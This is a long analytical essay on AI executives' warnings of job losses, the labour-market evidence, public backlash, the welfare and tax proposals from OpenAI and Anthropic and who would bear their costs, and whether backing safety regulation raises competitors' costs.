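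All these men profit when businesses adopt AI, so that shared interest can't explain why their forecasts differ so much.

### What has happened to jobs

Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, but unemployment has not begun to climb towards 10%. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate was 4.0% in November 2026. Official figures also showed that employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and that the unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force. Economists disagreed about whether this was bad news. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought employers were simply running out of people to hire.

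Anthropic's own economists have found little effect so far. In March 2026 they published an index meant to give early warning of white-collar job losses, and it contained only "limited evidence" that AI had affected joblessness, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). Peter McCrory based his July assessment partly on the finding that unemployment had not worsened among people whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates, relative to people in less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. McCrory did see weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, and he conceded that AI capable of automating innovation could bring something closer to what Amodei fears.

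*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. About 60% expected no effect on jobs, and around 5% expected a cut of more than 5%, according to NBER's summary of the results, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so they may expect larger cuts now.

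The clearest sign of harm is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by three Stanford economists first released in 2025, analyses payroll records of millions of American workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises the latest version. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more.

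National unemployment can easily stay low despite a gap of this size. If these young workers would otherwise have held 3% of all jobs, a 19% shortfall is less than 0.6% of total employment, and some of those affected will have found other work.

It is less certain that AI caused the gap. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and some of it emerged before generative AI was widely used. They call their results descriptive, not causal.

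Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in official survey data. They compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers, and recent graduates with older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't get a junior programming job and works in a shop instead is not unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, partly supports this explanation. It reports that initial earnings fell by 13% among the new graduates most exposed to AI, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. But their initial employment also fell by 5 percentage points, which is harder to reconcile with Fairlie and Wu's findings.

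French data resemble the American payroll records. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. They found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

Some of the harm to workers may be to their pay rather than their employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It estimated that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, but detected no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that employment adjusted while base pay changed little. Edlich and Slok also found the largest losses among service workers and the lowest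 paid, whereas Amodei's forecast was about other workers.

AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, though nobody knows by how much. Amodei singled out this group, so he may have been right about who would suffer first. Job losses on the scale he described have not yet appeared. An analysis by Yale's Budget Lab on 14 October found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

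### What people are angry about

Far more people fear losing work to AI than have lost it. YouGov asked 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026 whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, while about 9% said AI had helped them win a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Jobs that employers never advertised could not be counted this way, and the payroll records suggest most of the harm lies there. But even with a generous allowance for those jobs, fear would still be much more common than job loss. More than 70% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI Just Yet*. The consultancy Mercer found that 40% of employees worldwide feared for their own jobs, up from 28% in 2024, according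 to the Miami Herald.

Most of this fear must have sources other than personal experience. Executives' warnings are an obvious possible source, but people also read about layoffs, use the products themselves and hear from children who can't find work. The polls do not separate these influences, so the first step of the argument, that forecasts of job losses lead to hostility, is plausible but unmeasured.

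Americans' general opinion of AI has worsened. In March 2026, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety* (2026), a Newser summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Angelo cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively.

These totals mix several grievances. Angelo mentions rising electricity bills and danger to children alongside jobs. In a 2025 Heartland survey, 72% of American adults had concerns about AI, but Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) lists only privacy, security, transparency and bias from that survey. Even the violence in the spring of 2026 seems to have had causes other than job losses. Police accused a 20-year-old of throwing a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home and found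 a manifesto in which he warned of human extinction. Someone else fired 13 shots into the house of an Indiana councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a sign reading "no data centers".

Different laws would address these grievances. People who blame data centres for their electricity bills may want to stop construction or make the operators pay more for power. Parents may want age limits on chatbots. A paralegal who can't find work needs an income. If AI companies gave displaced workers generous financial support, the first two groups would still be just as angry. The NBC figure therefore can't show that fear of job losses in particular is pushing companies towards any policy.

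### From public anger to law

The Brookings commentary argues from history that public alarm about a new technology eventually produces regulation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a longtime political operative, expects the same. He said in Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* that politicians claim to lead, but "what they typically do is they follow where the voters are".

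Stigler's theory gives some reason to agree. He thought industries got their way because each voter lost too little from a bad rule to pay attention. Losing a career is a large loss, so someone who fears it has good reason to follow what Congress does about AI.

There is also some direct evidence that executives' forecasts reach legislators. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. In announcing it, Hawley cited projections that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, the range Amodei had given six months earlier. A reporting requirement is much milder than a heavy tax, though, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. According to the Axios article, Congress has repeatedly stalled on technology policy, including on privacy and social media, which voters were also unhappy about.

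State legislatures move faster. Lehane told Axios that OpenAI was concentrating on the states because its proposals had a better chance there, especially in an election year. If he is right, the states are also more likely to pass laws that AI companies oppose.

### How the companies have responded

Amodei has described this pressure openly. In his January essay, he supported higher taxes on the wealthy or on AI companies. His "pragmatic argument" to billionaires was that if they did not support a good tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*).

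His argument is that a company can gain by accepting mild rules to head off harsh ones. Suppose a company sees a 30% chance of a tax that would cost it $20 billion, an expected loss of $6 billion. Supporting a milder tax would cost it $3 billion for certain but cut the chance of the harsh one to 10%. Its expected loss would then be $3 billion plus $2 billion, or $5 billion, which is $1 billion less than if it did nothing. This reasoning holds even if the company doesn't care about displaced workers and no workers lose their jobs, as long as voters fear that they will. The weak evidence of job losses so far therefore does little to undermine this explanation.

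OpenAI's behaviour in April 2026 fits the explanation well. Within about two weeks, the company published proposals including a four-day working week and a public fund to share AI profits with citizens, and Lehane asked the industry to be more careful in how it talked about AI. He told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the talk was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences, and he wanted companies to explain why AI would be good for families. The Newser summary connects the proposals to public anxiety about jobs and inequality, and adds that blanket opposition to regulation had become politically risky. In the same summary, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described companies as trying to put themselves "in the driver's seat".

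Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, also cited public opinion, telling Axios that most Americans want the government to act on the issues where Anthropic has taken positions, which include AI's economic effects and energy. Her remark is weaker evidence of pressure than Lehane's, because a lobbyist will mention popular support for a policy whether the company adopted it recently or has long believed in it.

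Fear of public anger does not easily explain Altman's record. He asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but, according to the Brookings commentary, told it in May 2025 that no regulation was needed. The public had not become less worried about AI in between, but Trump had replaced Biden and repealed his executive order on AI. Altman seems to have followed the people in power more closely than the voters, at least until dealing with politicians and dealing with voters began to look like the same problem.

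Public anger over jobs also explains the call for a slowdown rather poorly, since neither of Amodei's reasons for it concerned jobs. It better explains the companies' tax and welfare proposals and their change of tone.

### Why warn of job losses at all?

Amodei has publicly forecast job losses, although an executive who cares about profit should keep quiet if such forecasts make the public hostile. People have explained his decision to speak in three ways.

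Amodei says he is being candid against his own interests. He told Axios in 2025 that the makers of AI had a duty to be honest about what was coming. He also suggested a "token tax", which would send perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model to the government, and which he said was obviously not in his economic interest. Lehane's complaint gives Amodei's claim some support, since a competitor's policy chief evidently thinks such talk is bad for business. The token tax is weaker evidence because it would cost Amodei money only if Congress acted on it, and Axios later noted that AI companies can propose sweeping policies knowing they will probably go nowhere.

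Anthropic's willingness to let McCrory publicly contradict its chief executive also suggests some candour. A company that only wanted to frighten people would have kept his findings to itself. But Anthropic gave up little by publishing them, because reassuring findings are useful too, particularly to a company preparing to sell shares to a nervous public.

Critics suspect that the warnings are advertising. An employer who hears that AI can do the work of half its junior staff may want to buy it. Axios called it ironic that Amodei gave the 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting his company's newest models. Angelo suggests that such statements may help justify AI companies' valuations, and Kahn read the January essay as partly marketing, though not insincere. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) describes "gleeful pronouncements of job destruction"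 by AI executives, which other industries then used to justify layoffs.

Amodei seems to have softened his warnings in front of customers and investors, where he should have been boldest if the warnings were advertising. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his change of tone from an Anthropic event for financial firms, held the same day, where his audience was the kind of employer that might replace junior staff. *Business Insider* reported a wider retreat from such talk before the companies' share sales, which also suggests that the warnings were not advertising. A promise to make staff ten times as productive is probably a better sales pitch than a warning of mass unemployment. The warnings did not persuade many buyers either. More than half a year after Amodei's first forecast, the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues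 still expected to lose less than 1% of their jobs to AI.

The warnings could also be preparation for regulation. A company that expects a backlash may gain by raising the problem first, because legislators will then come to it for data and ideas. Amodei's remark about the mob shows he has thought about what happens to companies that wait to raise it. By the time of the 2025 interview, Anthropic had set up an index of how people use Claude at work and a council of economic advisers, and he hoped both would inform the public debate.

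The timing makes this reading less convincing for the first warning than for the later ones. In May 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, was predicting that AI job losses would become a major issue only in the 2028 campaign. If the reading were right, Amodei would have been preparing for a threat that hardly anyone in Washington yet saw, and his warning would have helped create it. By January 2026 he was himself arguing for preparation, in an essay addressed partly to other rich people.

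## Company proposals for displaced workers and who would pay for them

In January, Amodei told billionaires to support a good tax before a mob designed a bad one, but he did not say what a good tax would be. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published proposals for helping people who lose work to AI. Both companies explain the help much more clearly than they explain who would pay for it.

### Anthropic's proposals

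Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) described nine policy ideas, mostly from outside economists, and sorted them by how badly AI might hurt workers. Subsidies for worker training and faster permits for data centres and power lines suited nearly any scenario. If AI caused measurable wage declines and job losses for much of the workforce, governments might help displaced workers retrain, and might tax computing power or tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For the most extreme scenarios, the ideas included a low annual tax on business wealth and public investment funds with stakes in AI companies.

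Anthropic said these ideas were not necessarily its own positions. It wrote that taxes on tokens and computing power deserved "serious study", even though they would reduce its revenue and profit. The only idea it said it had "consistently advocated" was faster permits, which would help it get computing power sooner.

Amodei took firmer positions in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026. He wanted the government to collect better data on job losses and to slow them with training grants and tax breaks for employers who keep their staff. He also favoured wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thought much of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. One form would be a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He suggested funding it by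 taxing "relevant companies" or by raising the tax on capital gains, which are profits from selling assets such as shares.

Anthropic (2026) gave the details in an Economic Policy Framework, released with the essay, which ties its proposals to the US unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for employers who retain staff | Mostly taxpayers; shares in AI companies might help fund the accounts |
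| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, retraining, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules on the pace of displacement | Taxpayers, with no new tax proposed |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly including a basic income | Investors, consumers or AI companies, depending on the taxes Congress chose |

The investment accounts would build on those the federal government already provides for newborn children. Anthropic wants to open the accounts to young adults and workers in exposed jobs first, and eventually to everyone of working age. It admits that they would grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon.

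AI companies would face special taxes only in the last row, if at all. Anthropic considers new taxes at that point because the US taxes wages more heavily than capital. If income shifted from workers to owners, the government would collect a smaller share of it just as more people needed support. The possible taxes include levies on AI use, but also higher capital gains taxes and broad taxes on consumption. Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this scenario. It promised to pay "our fair share" without giving an amount.

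The trigger is also far above the unemployment rate in November 2026, which was 4.0%. The post-war peak was 14.8%, in April 2020, and the rate in 1933 was about 25%. If Anthropic means the 1933 peak, unemployment could rise to the top of Amodei's 10–20% forecast without reaching the level at which his company would consider paying a special tax.

Taxes on tokens and computing power had been in the middle scenario of the October list. The comparison isn't exact, because the ideas on that list were other people's and its middle scenario had no unemployment figure. But Anthropic put off the taxes that would cost it most, while taxpayer-funded benefits could start at once.

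Unemployment is also a poor measure of the harm so far, since weaker hiring of young people barely affects the national rate. Anthropic acknowledges that pay and job quality can decline while people stay employed, and it asks governments to watch wages and labour's share of national income, but it doesn't attach a trigger to either. A recession unrelated to AI can also push unemployment to 10%, as one did in October 2009. Someone would have to work out how much of the rise AI had caused, and for this Anthropic proposes a small government unit and reporting requirements for AI companies, including itself.

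The firmest commitments are those Anthropic can keep without Congress. Fortune (2026) reports that the company announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, up from the $10 million it had committed the previous autumn. None of this money replaces lost wages. Amodei also wrote that AI companies should cover the electricity price increases their data centres cause, and that Anthropic had pledged to do so. That pledge has a direct cost to the company, but it helps households with their bills whether or not anyone in them has lost a job to AI.

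According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the June proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Anthropic was therefore unlikely to have to pay its fair share soon, however large that share turned out to be.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI released policy ideas on 6 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, proposes shifting taxes towards capital and "AI-driven gains", so that public programmes would still have money if income from work fell. A Public Wealth Fund would invest on behalf of all citizens, including those "not invested in financial markets" (OpenAI's paper, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). Under the proposals, employers would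 turn productivity gains into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours, and benefits such as healthcare would follow workers from job to job.

OpenAI also wants cash payments, training and wage insurance to expand automatically when disruption exceeds "defined thresholds", but the summary does not specify the thresholds, the tax rates or the size of the fund. In principle, owners of capital, including OpenAI's investors, would pay most of the cost. Like Anthropic's October list, OpenAI's includes a proposal that would help the company directly, in this case faster expansion of the electricity grid.

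OpenAI commits to even less than Anthropic does. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. By June the company had received more than 400 responses.

Sam Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), written when he had less to lose, specified how much companies would pay, which the 2026 summary does not. It proposed that companies above a certain value give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, or $25 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and the fund would distribute money and shares to all adult citizens. Altman published the essay more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the idea of a public fund was not a response to the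 recent anger about AI.

In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) links OpenAI's paper to growing competition and the pressures of a coming share sale. OpenAI did have reason to want good publicity that spring, but a proposal to raise taxes on AI profits is unlikely to appeal to investors if they expect Congress to pass it.

How much either company's plan for public ownership would cost its shareholders depends on how the government gets the shares. If the government buys them at the market price, taxpayers pay and AI companies gain a large new investor. If the companies have to give the shares away, existing shareholders pay because they are left with a smaller part of the business. Public ownership may also benefit the companies politically, since citizens who own AI shares would lose money if a strict law lowered the share price.

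### What a tax on AI sales would raise

In 2025, Amodei suggested a 3% token tax. On $40 billion of AI sales, the tax would raise $1.2 billion a year. Divided among a million displaced workers, that comes to $1,200 each, or $100 a month.

This would be enough for a modest retraining programme but would not come close to replacing a salary. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, whose plan for displaced workers appears in Anthropic's October list, suggested starting with about $700 million a year. Paying each of the million workers $30,000 a year would cost $30 billion, three-quarters of all the sales.

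If AI displaced more people, AI companies would presumably sell more and the tax would raise more. But the revenue would grow only with what employers spend on AI, which can be much less than what they save on wages. Suppose an employer replaces a worker who earns $60,000 a year with AI that costs $10,000. The tax raises $300. The employer keeps the $50,000 it saves, or passes it on to customers if competition forces its prices down. As AI gets cheaper, it can replace more workers, but the tax raises less for each of them.

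Other taxes on Anthropic's list would collect more of that $50,000. A capital gains tax would collect part of it when the employer's shareholders sold their shares at a higher price, and a consumption tax would collect part when anyone spent the money. People who had nothing to do with AI would also pay these taxes, including displaced workers buying groceries.

### Who would bear the tax

A company that pays a tax to the government can recover some of the money by raising its prices. Economists use the term tax incidence for the question of who bears a tax after prices adjust. The answer depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to a change in price. For a small tax in a competitive market:

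buyers' share = e_s / (e_s + e_d)

Here e_s is the percentage by which sellers expand supply when the price they receive rises by 1%, and e_d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. If e_s is 2 and e_d is 1, buyers bear two-thirds of the tax. A $3 tax on $100 worth of AI use would then raise the price to $102 and leave the seller with $99. Of the $1.2 billion in the example, customers would bear $800 million and developers $400 million.

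It is hard to estimate how developers and customers would split a tax on AI sales, because prices and quality change every few months. Developers would have to absorb more of the tax if many customers could switch to a free model on their own computers, which the tax wouldn't apply to. If competition already kept prices close to costs, developers would have to pass most of the tax on. The formula also fails when a few companies dominate the market, because they choose their prices and may pass on more or less than it predicts.

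A tax that customers bear makes replacing people with AI slightly more expensive, but a 3% tax would save few jobs. Even if the employer in the example bore the whole tax, the AI would cost $10,300 instead of $10,000, still far less than the worker's $60,000. Any part of the tax that developers bore would fall on their shareholders, including staff who own shares, and perhaps on chip makers if developers bought less computing power.

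Amodei was right that a token tax would go against his economic interest, but Anthropic would probably lose less than it paid in tax. Its competitors would face the same rate, so it would have little reason to fear losing customers to them. Under the capital gains tax he mentioned in June, Anthropic would pay nothing, but Amodei and its other shareholders would pay more when they sold their shares.

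### Slowing deployment to protect jobs

The need for aid would be smaller if employers replaced people more slowly. Amodei wrote in his January essay that AI companies could steer business customers towards doing more with the same staff, which "may buy us some time", as Fortune (2026) reported. He conceded that any competitive AI company would also have to serve customers who wanted to cut staff.

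Anthropic proposed stronger measures in June. If unemployment reached about 10%, it would support government rules and incentives for individual firms to "manage the pace of displacement". It said these must apply uniformly, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. It is unclear whether the rules would apply to the companies that sell AI, the employers that use it, or both.

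Amodei said in December that deployment may have to slow because of employment risks. 格隆汇 reported this on 7 December together with his views on a global pause. He had posted those views on X late the previous evening, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He opposed a pause by the US industry alone but wrote that it should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", as quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He said a global pause would give at least an extra year or two for research on safety and on making AI systems do what people intend.

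Reuters' account of the post doesn't mention jobs, so the evidence for his remark about employment is two brief reports, by 格隆汇 and EconoTimes, neither of which quotes him on it. He may only have been repeating the June position, under which the government would slow deployment if unemployment reached about 10%. If he meant that deployment should slow now, with unemployment at 4.0%, he had dropped that threshold and was asking for a change that could reduce Anthropic's sales almost immediately.

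The remark is the most direct example of an economic reason for a position on pace, but it refers to workers' losses. If Amodei was recommending slower deployment, that would be evidence against the claim that his calls for restraint serve Anthropic's finances. The evidence would be weaker if the rules slowed Anthropic's competitors too, because limiting everyone's sales can keep prices up, as quotas on imported oil did. He might also expect public anger over jobs to cost Anthropic more than the lost sales.

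### Did employers want the welfare state?

Political scientists have long argued about a similar question in the history of the welfare state. The Social Security Act of 1935 created national old-age pensions and unemployment insurance in the US, funded partly by payroll taxes on employers. Executives including Gerard Swope of General Electric and Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak sat on the advisory council that discussed the plans, but the National Association of Manufacturers opposed the bill.

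Peter Swenson, in *Capitalists against Markets* (2002), argues that some important employers had their own economic reasons to accept such laws. Large American firms that already paid good wages and benefits were losing business in the Depression to competitors that paid neither. A tax on every employer would make it harder for those competitors to undercut them. In Swenson's account, reformers understood this and designed laws they expected these employers to support eventually, even if few asked for them beforehand. Swedish employers accepted such laws because they were short of workers and wanted to stop one another from luring staff away with company benefits.

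Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that most employers were adapting to a political threat. Before the Depression, a state that taxed employers to pay for benefits risked driving them to another state, so few states tried. The Depression weakened business politically and moved the decision to Washington, and employers couldn't escape a federal tax by moving to another state. Executives who saw that some law was coming then worked for one they could accept. Their support shows which of the remaining options they preferred, but they might have preferred no law at all.

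Swenson's explanation would mean that AI companies support taxes or worker aid to gain an advantage over competitors. Hacker and Pierson's would mean that they do so to avoid something worse. The form of tax that a company asks for could help distinguish between the two. A levy of 50 cents per million tokens adds 5% to the price of a model that sells for $10 per million tokens, but 50% to the price of one that sells for $1. If Swenson's explanation applies, sellers of expensive models should campaign for a fixed levy and sellers of cheap ones should oppose it. If Hacker and Pierson's applies, all the companies should become more willing to accept a tax as the threat of something worse grows, and each should try to keep the tax low. Anthropic has named tokens, computing power and revenue as possible bases for a levy without choosing one, so its position doesn't yet support either explanation.

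The timing of the proposals gives somewhat more evidence. Altman's 2021 fund and Amodei's 2025 token tax both came before the companies faced much pressure over jobs, so they are hard to explain as adaptation to it. They don't support Swenson's explanation either, because neither proposal obviously hurt a competitor more than its author's own company. The simplest explanation is that both men thought some redistribution would be necessary. OpenAI's company paper appeared in the same weeks as Chris Lehane's warnings about public opinion, so it fits Hacker and Pierson's explanation better.

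Amodei's June essay is harder to classify. He wrote that "a remarkable public backlash" had helped to make policymakers unusually open to action. He also described hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety, which gives a company that needs data centres a reason to want that anxiety relieved. But he rejected the view that AI had a public relations problem and called the public's concern democratic accountability "working as it should". Someone who has wanted a policy for years may welcome a backlash that makes it possible, and someone who fears the backlash may offer the same policy to calm it. The first would keep pressing for the policy even if the public lost interest, while the second could then drop it.

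A detailed bill would force Anthropic to take a position sooner. If a congressional committee drafted a tax on AI revenue that began at 10% unemployment, the company's lobbyists would have to support it, oppose it or ask for a higher threshold. If a court ever released Anthropic's internal memos on that decision, as courts did with Philip Morris's, the memos would be better evidence than either essay.

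## Safety rules and protection from competitors

A levy of 50 cents per million tokens would hurt sellers of cheap AI models more than sellers of expensive ones. Safety rules can also burden companies unequally, since one developer may easily afford a test that another cannot. Critics who accuse AI companies of using regulation to keep out competitors usually have this unequal burden in mind.

### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

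The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained the mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that sells below cost to drive out competitors loses money immediately and may never recover it. If it raises its competitors' costs instead, they will sell less or charge more, so it can immediately raise its own price or win customers. It gains even if every competitor stays in business. Salop and Scheffman drew on a study of American coal mining, where large mechanised mines could afford an industry-wide wage rise that badly hurt small mines with more manual work.

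A safety rule can increase an AI company's profit even if it raises the company's own costs, provided that the market price rises by more than the company's average cost does. Suppose a testing rule adds 10 cents to a leading developer's cost of processing a million tokens, and $1 to its smaller competitors' cost. If the competitors' higher costs push the market price up by 50 cents, the leader earns 40 cents more per million tokens. If the price rises by only 5 cents because customers can switch to a free model, the leader earns 5 cents less.

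Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed, because a company needs a security team and a safety report however much it sells. A fixed cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. A fixed cost doesn't make the next million tokens more expensive to process, so a company that stays in business has little reason to raise its price. It reduces competition mainly when it leads small companies to close, sell themselves to larger ones or never start.

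The extra cost also depends on what a company already does. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to make the whole industry adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. If Anthropic spends the $20 million anyway, such a law adds nothing to its costs, while a competitor that has spent nothing must pay the full amount. But a company that had adopted the tests purely out of concern for safety would be in the same position, and would also want its competitors to adopt them.

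### What an exemption for smaller companies changes

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, among other duties. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If complying with such a law cost $20 million a year, the exemption would change the burden as follows:

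| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |
| $450 million | 4.4% | 0% |
| $550 million | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption gives the smallest company an advantage over the others and shifts the heaviest burden to companies just above the threshold. A company whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would spend all of the increase on compliance. Mid-sized companies are also the most likely to challenge the leaders soon, so a threshold can protect start-ups and still discourage the competitors that most threaten the leaders. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

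The $20 million figure is only an illustration, and SB 53 probably costs less, because it mostly requires documents that the largest developers were already producing. Amodei has cited SB 53's revenue threshold, and a similar one in New York's RAISE Act, as ways to spare smaller companies. But Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions free them from higher compliance costs. SB 53 still places some lighter duties on smaller companies that train very large models.

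Few small companies train such models, though. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 calculations cost about $140 million. Newer chips will lower this cost, but a company that can pay anything close to it can probably afford $20 million for compliance. Computing power is a much higher barrier than SB 53 for a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Amodei has made a similar point, that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running models takes so much computing.

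A fixed computing threshold will also cover more companies as training gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 calculations by the end of 2028. They found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover a much steadier number, around 15 new models a year. A company that wanted to burden its smaller competitors would prefer the fixed threshold, because it would cover more of them over time without any change to the rule.

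### Who would pay for the rules that companies have backed

The heads of the leading developers all want rules for the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe, but they have proposed different institutions. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares their proposals. Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman has proposed an international forum led by the US, which would certify countries and companies and make them comply by controlling their access to markets and frontier models.

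In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing before its release. The tester would be either a public agency or a private organisation authorised by the government. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers grow faster. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas.

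Anthropic would also have to pay for these tests and could lose revenue while it waited for results. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annualized sales were $65 billion in August. If a new model would have raised sales by 10%, a two-month delay would cost the company about $1.1 billion. A start-up waiting to release its first model would lose far fewer dollars, but it would have nothing to sell, while Anthropic could keep selling its older models. Mid-sized American developers above the computing threshold would therefore probably bear the largest cost relative to their size.

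Chinese developers would have to let evaluators approved by the US government examine their models or give up American customers. They might avoid the tests by publishing a model from abroad, but then the American companies that hosted it could become responsible for compliance. An official with the power to block releases could also use it against a foreign company for political reasons. Amodei asks for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and these would benefit Anthropic as well.

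Hassabis's industry-funded body would give the leading companies another advantage. They would presumably pay most of its budget and employ many of the experts it needed, so they would be well placed to influence its standards. Axios reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams they would need.

**Licensing.** In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. Licensing a company restricts competition more directly than testing its models, because the agency can keep the company out of the market. Stigler's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept out new trunk airlines for decades. The FAA, which Amodei chose as his model, certifies that aircraft and airlines are safe but doesn't decide how many airlines the market needs. However, an AI agency with broad discretion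 over releases could start to act like the Civil Aeronautics Board.

The cost of a licence would fall mainly on companies that did not yet have one. Under Altman's newer proposal, Chinese developers could also lose access to American and allied markets if China stayed outside the forum.

**Security for model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Amodei wants developers of advanced models to protect their weights to a strong standard and test their defences regularly, which can be expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, describes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the best state-run hackers.

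Leading developers have good commercial reasons to protect their model weights even if no law requires it, since a thief would get their most valuable product for free. A security rule would therefore raise their costs less than those of a mid-sized developer whose model is less valuable to steal. The rule would also make it harder for competitors, including Chinese ones, to steal a leading American model.

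**Limits on open-weight models.** Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and adapt them. Many companies can then sell access to the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A developer that keeps its weights secret can charge more only if its model is sufficiently better. A limit on open-weight models would therefore protect the leading developers' prices more than any other rule in this debate.

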